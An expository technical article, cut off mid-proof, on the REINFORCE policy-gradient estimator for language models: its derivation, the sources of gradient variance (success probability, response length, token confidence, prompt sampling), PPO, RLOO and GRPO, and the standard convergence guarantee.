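# Gradient variance in REINFORCE and the convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning for language models

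## How REINFORCE trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from numerical scores for its own attempts. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. REINFORCE is the simplest of the methods they use, and the more elaborate ones are mostly modifications of it. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the name as an abbreviation of the update rule: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". These factors are now called the learning rate, the reward minus a reference value, and the gradient of a log-probability.

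Each training step starts with a prompt $x$ drawn from a collection $D$. The model then generates a response $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The response ends with an end-of-sequence token. A scoring procedure then gives the whole response a single number, the reward $R(x,y)$, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make well-rewarded responses more probable. Training repeats this for thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

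The reward usually comes from a reward model or an automatic checker. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model, a second neural network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic checker, which compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or runs generated code against tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning to verifiable rewards. It reports that DeepSeek-V3 scores 39.2 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its counterpart after reinforcement learning, scores 71.0.

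### Why the expected reward resists ordinary differentiation

The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The probability of a response with $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}).$$

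Training aims to raise the *expected reward*, the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy would give to them:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\Big].$$

This is a smooth function of $\theta$, so it has a gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$, the vector of partial derivatives that points in the direction of steepest increase. We can't compute the gradient by evaluating the sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ responses of length 1,000.

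Sampling a few responses and differentiating their rewards does not work either. Backpropagation, which computes a neural network's gradients using the chain rule, needs every step of a computation to vary smoothly, and sampling a token does not. A tiny change in $\theta$ either leaves the sampled token the same or switches it to a different one. A reward computed by running unit tests also has no derivative with respect to the response text.

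Williams considered whether one could backpropagate through the random choice anyway. This works for a draw from a normal distribution, because the draw equals $\mu+\sigma z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise, and that expression is differentiable in $\mu$ and $\sigma$. It fails in general for a yes-or-no output. Suppose the output $y$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the reward equals $y$. The expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. Writing the reward as $y^2$ gives the same reward at both possible outputs, but its slope with respect to $y$ is $2y$, which averages to $2p$ instead of 1. The slope depends on how the reward is defined between 0 and 1, where no output ever falls.

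### The log-derivative identity

REINFORCE avoids the problem by differentiating the probabilities and leaving the reward alone. The chain rule gives $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, or equivalently $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Hence

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla J(\theta)&=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]\\
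&=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line moves the derivative inside the sum, which is valid because a cap on response length makes the number of possible responses finite. We differentiate only $\pi_\theta$ because neither the prompts nor (for now) the rewards depend on $\theta$. The second line substitutes the identity. The third line rewrites the sum weighted by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as an average over responses drawn from the policy, which we can estimate by sampling.

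The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the *score*. The REINFORCE estimator for one sampled response is reward times score,

$$g=R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

and for a batch it is the average of these vectors. The derivation shows that $\mathbb{E}[g]=\nabla J(\theta)$. An estimator whose expectation equals the quantity it estimates is *unbiased*, and averaging several such estimates preserves the property. The trainer then moves the parameters a small step along the estimate, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,g$, with learning rate $\eta$.

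Backpropagation can still compute the gradient of a *fixed* response's log-probability, because that log-probability is a smooth function of $\theta$. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, uses the same computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the GRPO algorithm, compares the two methods. Both add up gradients of token log-probabilities, but supervised fine-tuning gives every text a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning samples the texts from the model and weights them according to the reward.

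In a toy model, every response has two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. The first is *a* with probability $p_1=1/(1+e^{-\theta_1})$ and the second, independently, with probability $p_2=1/(1+e^{-\theta_2})$. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its parameter is $1-p$ when the token is *a* and $-p$ when it is *b*. Both parameters are set to 0, so $p_1=p_2=\tfrac12$, and the checker assigns a reward of 1 to *aa* and 0 to anything else.

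| Response | Probability | Score | Reward | Estimate $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1/4 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| *ab* | 1/4 | (1/2, −1/2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| *ba* | 1/4 | (−1/2, 1/2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| *bb* | 1/4 | (−1/2, −1/2) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The last column averages to $(\tfrac18,\tfrac18)$. Direct calculation gives the same result, since here $J=p_1p_2$ and its derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ is $p_1(1-p_1)p_2=\tfrac18$. But no single sample produces that vector. The estimate is four times too long with probability $\tfrac14$ and zero otherwise.

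### The score has mean zero

The four scores in the table cancel. This is true of every policy at every $\theta$, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

A constant multiplied by the score averages to zero, so a trainer can subtract a baseline (a reference value such as the average reward) from the reward without biasing the gradient.

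Many training runs subtract a penalty $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from the reward, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, to keep the policy from drifting too far. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) includes this penalty in $R$. The reward then depends on $\theta$, which the derivation above did not account for, and differentiating it adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. This term is a constant times the mean score, which is zero, so the REINFORCE formula still holds. According to Lambert, many recent setups for reasoning tasks drop the penalty altogether.

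### One action or many

Reinforcement learning theory speaks of a learner that takes *actions* in *states*. A language model fits this scheme in two ways. One can treat the entire response as a single action in answer to the prompt, a setting known as a contextual bandit. Or one can treat each token as an action, with the prompt and the text so far as the state. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so

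$$g=R(x,y)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)+\dots+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})\big].$$

In the toy model, the score of *ab* is $(\tfrac12,0)$ from the first token plus $(0,-\tfrac12)$ from the second. The two descriptions give the same estimator as long as there is a single reward at the end and every token receives it in full. Each token's score also has mean zero, given the text before it.

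Williams had already proved a theorem for this case in 1992, covering episodes with many steps and a single reward at the end. In practice the method was "especially slow", which Williams attributed to the way it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps. In a long solution to a mathematics problem, for example, the decisive idea gets the same weight as an irrelevant digression.

The token view becomes useful once each token can have its own weight. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved the general result, the policy gradient theorem, which weights each action by the expected reward from that point on. The formula needs no term for how changing the parameters alters the states that the learner visits. They held that learning a value function, a predictor of future reward, seemed essential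 for rapid progress, and remarked that REINFORCE had "received relatively little attention". Ahmadian and colleagues, by contrast, argue that language models don't require modeling partial responses, because only complete responses are scored. Zhou, Ye and colleagues present both views in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) and treat the whole response as the action in much of their analysis.

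### Measuring the noise with the trace of a covariance matrix

Unbiasedness describes the average update, but it does not determine where a particular run of updates ends up. Williams (1992) listed the lack of a general convergence theory among the main disadvantages of REINFORCE. His example is a special case of the method in which a learner has two possible actions and receives rewards of 0 or 1. The learner's expected movement is always toward the better action, yet it settles on the worse one with some nonzero probability, much as a random walk with a favorable drift can still hit the wrong barrier. So one also needs a measure of how far individual estimates scatter.

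For a single random number that measure is the variance, the expected squared distance from the mean. A gradient estimate is a vector with one coordinate per parameter. If $g$ has mean $\mu$, its *covariance matrix* is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[(g-\mu)(g-\mu)^{\top}\big].$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\mathbb{E}[(g_i-\mu_i)(g_j-\mu_j)]$. On the diagonal stand the variances of the separate coordinates, and off the diagonal stand the covariances, which record whether two coordinates tend to err together. The *trace* is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it has a simple geometric meaning:

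$$\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(g)=\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i-\mu_i)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g-\mu\rVert^2\big].$$

For an unbiased estimator $\mu$ is the true gradient, so the trace is the expected squared error. This number is the *gradient variance*, $\sigma^2$, of the single-response REINFORCE estimator. (A biased estimator has a larger expected squared error: the trace plus the squared length of the bias.)

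In the toy model each coordinate of $g$ is $\tfrac12$ with probability $\tfrac14$ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14-\big(\tfrac18\big)^2=\tfrac{3}{64}$. The two coordinates always take the same value, so their covariance is $\tfrac{3}{64}$ as well:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(g)=\begin{pmatrix}3/64&3/64\\3/64&3/64\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma^2=\tfrac{3}{64}+\tfrac{3}{64}=\tfrac{3}{32}.$$

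Averaging the squared distances from the true gradient gives the same variance. The squared distance from the true gradient $(\tfrac18,\tfrac18)$ is $\tfrac{9}{32}$ for the estimate $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $\tfrac{1}{32}$ for the estimate $(0,0)$, so the average is $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{9}{32}+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac{1}{32}=\tfrac{3}{32}$. The squared length of the true gradient is $\tfrac{1}{32}$, so even in this small problem the variance of a one-sample estimate is three times the squared length of the gradient it estimates.

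The trace does not capture the directions of the errors, and it would be the same if the errors in the two coordinates were independent. But it is a single number that we can estimate from the lengths of vectors, whereas the full covariance matrix of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries.

### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Three descendants of REINFORCE dominate the literature on language models. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) treats each token as an action and trains a value function, typically a network about as large as the policy, to supply a baseline for each token. It also reuses each batch for several updates, using importance weights to correct for the change in the policy and clipping to limit that change. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues credit to Kool and colleagues (2019), drops the value function. It samples several responses to each prompt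 and uses the mean reward of the other responses as each response's baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group of responses, but it subtracts the whole group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's clipping. Lambert shows that without the division, the GRPO and RLOO weights differ only by a constant factor.

Researchers dropped the value function mainly to save memory. PPO can require four large models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value function. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, though they tested it on dialogue and summarization with a learned reward model, not on long chains of reasoning.

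*DeepSeekMath* first ran GRPO in a form very close to REINFORCE. It sampled 64 responses per question and made one update after each round of sampling. The policy being updated is therefore the one that generated the responses, so every importance weight equals 1 and clipping has no effect. The update multiplies reward by score, with the reward centered and rescaled within the group, averages over the tokens of each response, and includes a penalty for drift. Current systems depart further from the derivation. Lambert reports that one to four updates per batch are common, and that generation and training often run in parallel on separate machines, so the responses come from a slightly outdated copy of the policy.

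## Where the variance comes from

Write $g=RS$ for the single-response estimator, where $R$ is the reward and $S$ is the score of the whole response. Its gradient variance follows from expanding a square:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g-\nabla J\rVert^2\big]&=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}[g]^{\top}\nabla J+\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\\
&=\mathbb{E}\big[R^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]-\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2.
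\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses $\mathbb{E}[g]=\nabla J$ and the fact that $R$ is a plain number, so it comes out of the norm as $R^2$.

The first term weights each response's squared score length, $\lVert S\rVert^2$, by its squared reward. If a checker awards 0 or 1, then $R^2=R$, failed responses contribute nothing, and the first term is the success probability times the average of $\lVert S\rVert^2$ among successful responses. The squared score length measures how much a response's log-probability changes when the parameters change slightly. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "energy" of a response. It depends on the model and the text, not on the reward. The subtracted term is the squared length of the true gradient, which is the signal part of the gradient estimate's average squared length.

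In the two-token toy model, every response has $\lVert S\rVert^2=\tfrac12$ and one in four earns the reward. The formula gives $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12-\tfrac1{32}=\tfrac3{32}$, which matches the earlier calculation.

### A model with two outcomes

Suppose that a model with a single parameter $\theta$ solves a problem with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the sigmoid function, and otherwise fails. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is $1-p$ on success and $-p$ on failure, as it is for a single token of the toy model.

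The estimate $g$ is therefore $1-p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $p(1-p)$, which is the true gradient, and its mean square is $p(1-p)^2$. Hence

$$\sigma^2=p(1-p)^2-p^2(1-p)^2=p(1-p)^3,\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{(\nabla J)^2}=\frac{p(1-p)^3}{p^2(1-p)^2}=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Success probability $p$ | True gradient | Variance | Variance / squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 | 99 |
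| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 0.0729 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1055 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0009 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

At $p=0.01$, on average 99 responses out of 100 give an estimate of exactly zero. The variance is only about 0.0097, less than a tenth of its maximum at $p=0.25$, but it is 99 times the squared gradient, so the standard deviation of one estimate is about ten times the gradient. As $p$ falls from 0.25 toward 0, the variance shrinks while its ratio to the squared gradient grows without limit. A trainer who monitored only the variance would therefore wrongly conclude that very hard problems give unusually clean gradients.

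The ratio $(1-p)/p$ is also a lower bound for any policy with rewards of 0 and 1, however many parameters it has. The true gradient is $p$ times the average score among successes. An average of squared lengths is at least the squared length of the average, so $\mathbb{E}[R^2\lVert S\rVert^2]\ge\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2/p$, and subtracting $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$ gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}\;\ge\;\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

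Equality holds when all successful responses have the same score, as in the toy model, where only *aa* succeeds and the ratio is exactly 3. A mathematics problem usually has many correct write-ups with different scores, so the ratio for a real model is higher.

Low success probabilities are common in practice. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a standard set of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed all 50 attempts on about 34% of the prompts, and the 7B version did so on 25.8%. The preprint carries a notice that they are investigating an unspecified issue in it. A model with a 6% chance of success would fail 50 times in a row less than 5% of the time, so the true success rate on most of these prompts is probably below 6%. At 6%, the ratio is already above 15.

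*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance as the mean squared score length times the variance of the reward signal. In the two-outcome model, this product is $p(1-p)\cdot p(1-p)$, which is 99 times too small at $p=0.01$. Splitting the average this way requires the reward to be unrelated to the score. But then the gradient would be zero, because the score has mean zero and so $\mathbb{E}[RS]=\mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[S]=0$. The product is at best a rough guide to which factors affect the variance.

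### Longer responses

Since $S$ is the sum of the token scores $s_t$, its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s_t\rVert^2\big]+2\sum_{j<t}\mathbb{E}\big[s_j^{\top}s_t\big].$$

Every term in the second sum is zero. To see this, fix the text before position $t$. The earlier score $s_j$ is then a known vector, while $s_t$ still averages to zero over the possible next tokens, so the product averages to zero too. *Think, then Score* (2026) contains this proof. The token scores need not be independent, since an early token can change how uncertain the model is at every later position. But they are uncorrelated, and that is enough for

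$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s_t\rVert^2\big].$$

If the per-token terms are of similar size, their sum grows about linearly with length. Similarly, the expected squared distance of a random walk from its start is $T$ after $T$ independent steps of length 1.

Extending this to $\sigma^2$ takes more care, because the reward multiplies the sum and depends on all the tokens at once. *Think, then Score* concludes that the variance grows at least in proportion to length, but it relies on the same simplifying assumption as before, that reward and score are independent. *COPC* (2026) shows without that assumption that the variance of a response's gradient is exactly the sum of the per-token variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of tokens. Those covariances can be large. Suppose that both tokens of the toy model share one parameter. The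 score of *aa* is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, and $\mathbb{E}[R^2S^2]=\tfrac14$. The two squared token scores contribute only $\tfrac18$, and the cross term, twice the product of the two scores, contributes the other $\tfrac18$.

The upper bound still holds for rewards between 0 and 1. Since $R^2\le1$, the variance is at most the sum of the per-token terms, $\sigma^2\le\sum_t\mathbb{E}[\lVert s_t\rVert^2]$.

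Measurements of the effect of response length are mixed. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, sampled 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to one mathematics question and computed the squared distance of each response's gradient from the average of all 128. They weighted the scores by GRPO's centered and rescaled reward, not the raw reward. In the attention matrices of the last layer, the squared distance rose in proportion to response length. Li and colleagues instead estimated $\lVert S\rVert^2$ from the model's output probabilities. They found that it varies widely among responses of the same length, and that longer responses to the same prompt can have smaller values.

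These findings are consistent with the identity above, which averages over all responses to a prompt. The identity does not apply separately to the responses that happen to be 2,000 tokens long. It also holds when the per-token terms differ enormously, in which case length is a poor guide to variance.

### One reward at the end

Some of the even spreading of credit that Williams blamed for the slowness of REINFORCE is avoidable when rewards arrive along the way. Let $r_k$ be the reward received after token $k$, so that $R=\sum_k r_k$. A token can't influence a reward that came before it, and by the mean-zero argument $\mathbb{E}[s_t\,r_k]=0$ whenever $k<t$. The trainer can therefore drop those products and multiply each score by the *reward-to-go*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

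$$g=\sum_t s_t\,G_t,\qquad G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}r_k.$$

Leaving out past rewards removes their noise without changing the expected gradient. Li and colleagues estimate that this halves the reward noise on average if every token has its own reward and all the rewards have equal variance.

Language models rarely have such rewards. In the usual setup, which Han and Hu (2026) describe in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the reward is zero at every token except the last, when the response is complete and the checker can grade it. Then $G_t=R$ for every $t$, so there are no past rewards to drop and the reward-to-go estimator is identical to the original.

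The same reward $R$ multiplies every token's score, even for tokens that had no effect on the outcome. In the toy model, we can add $n$ tokens that the checker ignores to each response, each a fair coin flip with its own parameter. Each added token contributes $\mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[s]=0$ to the true gradient but $\mathbb{E}[R^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac1{16}$ to the variance. The squared gradient stays at $\tfrac1{32}$ while the variance becomes $\tfrac3{32}+\tfrac n{16}$, so the ratio of variance to squared gradient becomes $3+2n$, which rises from 3 to 23 with ten added tokens.

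Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, analyze this effect for agents, models that act over many turns before they receive a reward. In their example, a coding agent debugs a repository. A few turns are critical, such as choosing which file to patch, but many are routine. Once the agent has decided to inspect the failing tests, it makes little difference whether it runs the full suite or a single test. Routine turns add nothing to the expected gradient, but they add variance whenever one final reward multiplies the whole response.

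They compare the whole-response estimator with an idealized one that weights each turn by its own effect on the expected reward, so that routine turns get a weight of exactly zero. As routine turns are added to a fixed number of critical turns, the variance of the whole-response estimator grows in proportion to the total number of turns, while the idealized estimator's variance stays bounded. The gap in signal-to-noise ratio (mean divided by standard deviation) then grows as $\rho^{-1/2}$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of turns that are critical. Cutting $\rho$ to a quarter of its value doubles the gap. In a simulated environment, this law explained 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range of $\rho$. They built the environment to satisfy their assumptions, so the close fit is better evidence that the algebra is correct than that the law holds for real agents.

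One of those assumptions is that the agent keeps exploring on routine turns. Pernot and Retault note that the scaling weakens when the policy becomes nearly deterministic on those turns.

### Confident tokens contribute little

Near-determinism matters because of how a language model turns its computations into probabilities. At each position the network outputs one number per vocabulary item, the *logit* $z_v$, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities $\pi(v)=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. For the sampled token $y$, $\log\pi(y)=z_y-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and differentiating gives

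$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(y)}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}1-\pi(y)&v=y\\-\pi(v)&v\ne y.\end{cases}$$

The squared norm of this logit gradient is

$$(1-\pi(y))^2+\sum_{v\neq y}\pi(v)^2=1-2\pi(y)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2.$$

*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) interprets the last sum as a collision probability, the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It is near 1 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and near 0 when the probability is spread over many.

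Suppose a model gives one token probability 0.99 and another 0.01. If it samples the likely token, the squared norm of the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the logits is $1-1.98+0.9802=0.0002$. If it samples the unlikely one, the squared norm is $1-0.02+0.9802=1.9602$, nearly ten thousand times as large. The unlikely token comes up only about once in a hundred draws, so the average squared norm is 0.0198. In general, the average is $1-\sum_v\pi(v)^2$, because the expected value of $\pi(y)$ is $\sum_v\pi(v)^2$.

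*Entropy*, $H=-\sum_v\pi(v)\log\pi(v)$, is a more common measure of uncertainty, and *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) relates it to the collision probability, which is at least $e^{-H}$. The average squared norm is therefore at most $1-e^{-H}$. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy at more than a million token positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to competition mathematics problems. It was below 0.01 at about half of the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. Where the entropy is below 0.01, so is the average squared norm, and a thousand such tokens contribute no more than about ten tokens at which the model has many equally likely choices. A long response made up mostly of these low-entropy tokens can therefore have a small score.

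However, the variance depends on gradients with respect to the parameters, not the logits. The step from logit gradients to parameter gradients is nearly exact for the last layer, because the gradient there is the product of the logit gradient and the layer's input, and Li and colleagues point out that modern architectures keep the length of that input almost constant. To extend the result to all parameters, they assume that the rest of the network passes gradients back equally in all directions, which is only an approximation.

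Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) independently support this in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They prove that, under mild conditions on the layers, the size of a token's gradient with respect to any layer's output lies between two multiples of $1-\pi(y)$. They also measured full parameter gradients while training a 7B model on logic puzzles and found that they were roughly proportional to $1-\pi(y)$. However, *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that rare tokens dominate the update only while the policy stays close to the one that generated the responses. After many updates on the same batch, clipping removes many rare tokens from the update.

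### Prompts add noise of their own

Most of these calculations hold the prompt fixed, but a training step draws its prompts at random. Han and Hu remark that for a fixed prompt, the estimator is unbiased only for that prompt's gradient. It is unbiased for $\nabla J$ when the prompt is also drawn at random. The variance $\sigma^2$ therefore includes differences between prompts' gradients.

Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each a copy of the two-outcome model with its own parameter and $p=\tfrac12$. The gradient of $J$ is $(\tfrac18,\tfrac18)$, but the first prompt's gradient is $(\tfrac14,0)$ and the second's is $(0,\tfrac14)$. Even with unlimited responses to one prompt, the estimate would miss $\nabla J$ by a squared distance of $\tfrac1{32}$. Sampling only one response adds $p(1-p)^3=\tfrac1{16}$, for a total variance of $\tfrac3{32}$, so a third of the variance comes from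 the choice of prompt.

Published figures often cover only the part of the variance that comes from sampling responses. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) analyzes the variance separately for each prompt to decide how many responses each should get. He and colleagues measured variance on a single question, so their result includes no variation between prompts.

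## The convergence guarantee and the place of variance in it

The convergence theory that Williams lacked in 1992 came later, from general research on optimization. It applies to REINFORCE because REINFORCE is a form of stochastic gradient ascent, which takes repeated steps along noisy gradient estimates. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that the sample complexity usually quoted for REINFORCE (the number of sampled responses sufficient for a stated accuracy) does not come directly from Williams's paper. Ghadimi and Lan (2013) proved the theorem behind that figure in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. One application they had in mind was an objective whose sampling distribution changes with the parameters, as the distribution of responses does in $J$.

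### Why the target is a small gradient

Ideally, a theorem would bound how far the trained policy's expected reward falls below the best achievable. If an objective is *concave*, meaning it never curves upward, any point with zero gradient is a global maximum. Expected reward is not concave in $\theta$, even in the two-outcome model, where $J=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ curves upward when the success probability is below $\tfrac12$ and downward when it is above. For a non-concave objective in many dimensions, a point with zero gradient can be a local maximum, a saddle point or a minimum.

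Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, recall that finding an approximate global optimum of a general nonconvex function is intractable. (They minimize, so their "nonconvex" corresponds to "nonconcave" for a reward.) Even testing whether a given point is a local optimum is intractable in general. Theorists therefore settle for an *ε-stationary point*, a $\theta$ at which

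$$\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) uses this target for REINFORCE and GRPO because policy gradient methods can fail to reach the optimal policy even when the policy depends on $\theta$ through a simple linear function.

### The premises

The guarantee rests on five premises:

1. $J$ has a finite upper bound $J^*$. Rewards between 0 and 1 ensure this. The initial gap $\Delta=J^*-J(\theta_0)$ is then at most 1 if $J^*$ is the best achievable value.
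2. The gradient of $J$ changes at a limited rate: $\lVert\nabla J(\theta)-\nabla J(\theta')\rVert\le L\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ for all $\theta$ and $\theta'$. A function with this property is *L-smooth*.
3. The single-response estimate is unbiased, $\mathbb{E}[g]=\nabla J(\theta)$.
4. One finite number $\sigma^2$ bounds the gradient variance at every $\theta$. This is the *bounded-variance assumption*, and whether it holds for a language model is a separate question.
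5. Every update uses $B$ fresh responses, which the current policy generates independently of one another.

The constant $L$ is a bound on curvature. In the two-outcome model the second derivative of $J$ is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which never exceeds 0.097 in size, so $L=0.097$ will do. For a language model, *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives a value from an assumption about single tokens. Differentiating the log-derivative identity once more gives the matrix of second derivatives,

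$$\nabla^2J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,(SS^{\top}+\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta)\big].$$

Suppose that rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size, responses have $n$ tokens and the vocabulary has $V$ entries. Suppose also that the log-probability of each token has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most $\ell$. The second term then contributes at most $R_{\max}n\ell$. The first contributes at most $R_{\max}\mathbb{E}[\lVert S\rVert^2]$, and the paper bounds the mean squared score length by $2n\ell\log V$. Together they give

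$$L\le R_{\max}\,n\,\ell\,(2\log V+1).$$

With responses of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and rewards up to 1, this bound on the curvature is about $24{,}000\,\ell$. A larger mean squared score length therefore raises both the variance and the bound.

A single $L$ for all prompts and all $\theta$ is pessimistic. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* shows, for its linear model, that the variance of the reward on a prompt controls the curvature of that prompt's objective. In the two-outcome model, too, the curvature is at most the reward variance, $p(1-p)$. Prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails therefore have little curvature and could tolerate larger steps. The paper interprets GRPO's division by the standard deviation as a way to take these larger steps.

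The fifth premise has two parts. Responses are drawn from the current policy, which keeps the estimate unbiased, and they are independent within a batch, so averaging $B$ of them divides the variance by $B$. Strictly, independence requires a new prompt for each response, because responses to the same prompt share the noise from the choice of prompt. Across updates, Ghadimi and Lan assume only that the noise in each estimate has mean zero given everything that happened before, which is weaker than independence.

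### The proof, step by step

Let $\hat g_t$ be the average of the $B$ estimates at update $t$. Each update is $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\hat g_t$, with a constant learning rate $\eta$. From here on, $T$ is the number of updates, not tokens.

The first step turns smoothness into a statement about reward. Consider a move from $\theta$ to $\theta+d$. After a fraction $s$ of the move, the gradient has changed by at most $Ls\lVert d\rVert$, so the slope along the path has dropped by at most $Ls\lVert d\rVert^2$. Integrating over $s$ from 0 to 1 gives

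$$J(\theta+d)\ge J(\theta)+\nabla J(\theta)^{\top}d-\frac L2\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The middle term is the gain that a straight-line extrapolation predicts. The last term is the most that curvature can reduce that gain, and it grows with the square of the distance moved.

The second step substitutes the actual move, $d=\eta\hat g_t$:

$$J(\theta_{t+1})\ge J(\theta_t)+\eta\,\nabla J(\theta_t)^{\top}\hat g_t-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\lVert\hat g_t\rVert^2.$$

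The third step averages over the responses that the policy might generate at $\theta_t$. The estimate appears linearly in the middle term, so its noise averages out and leaves $\eta\lVert\nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2$. In the last term it appears squared, and there the noise remains. The expansion that gave the formula for $\sigma^2$ applies to the batch average too:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat g_t\rVert^2\big]=\lVert\nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2 +\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g_t)\le\lVert\nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

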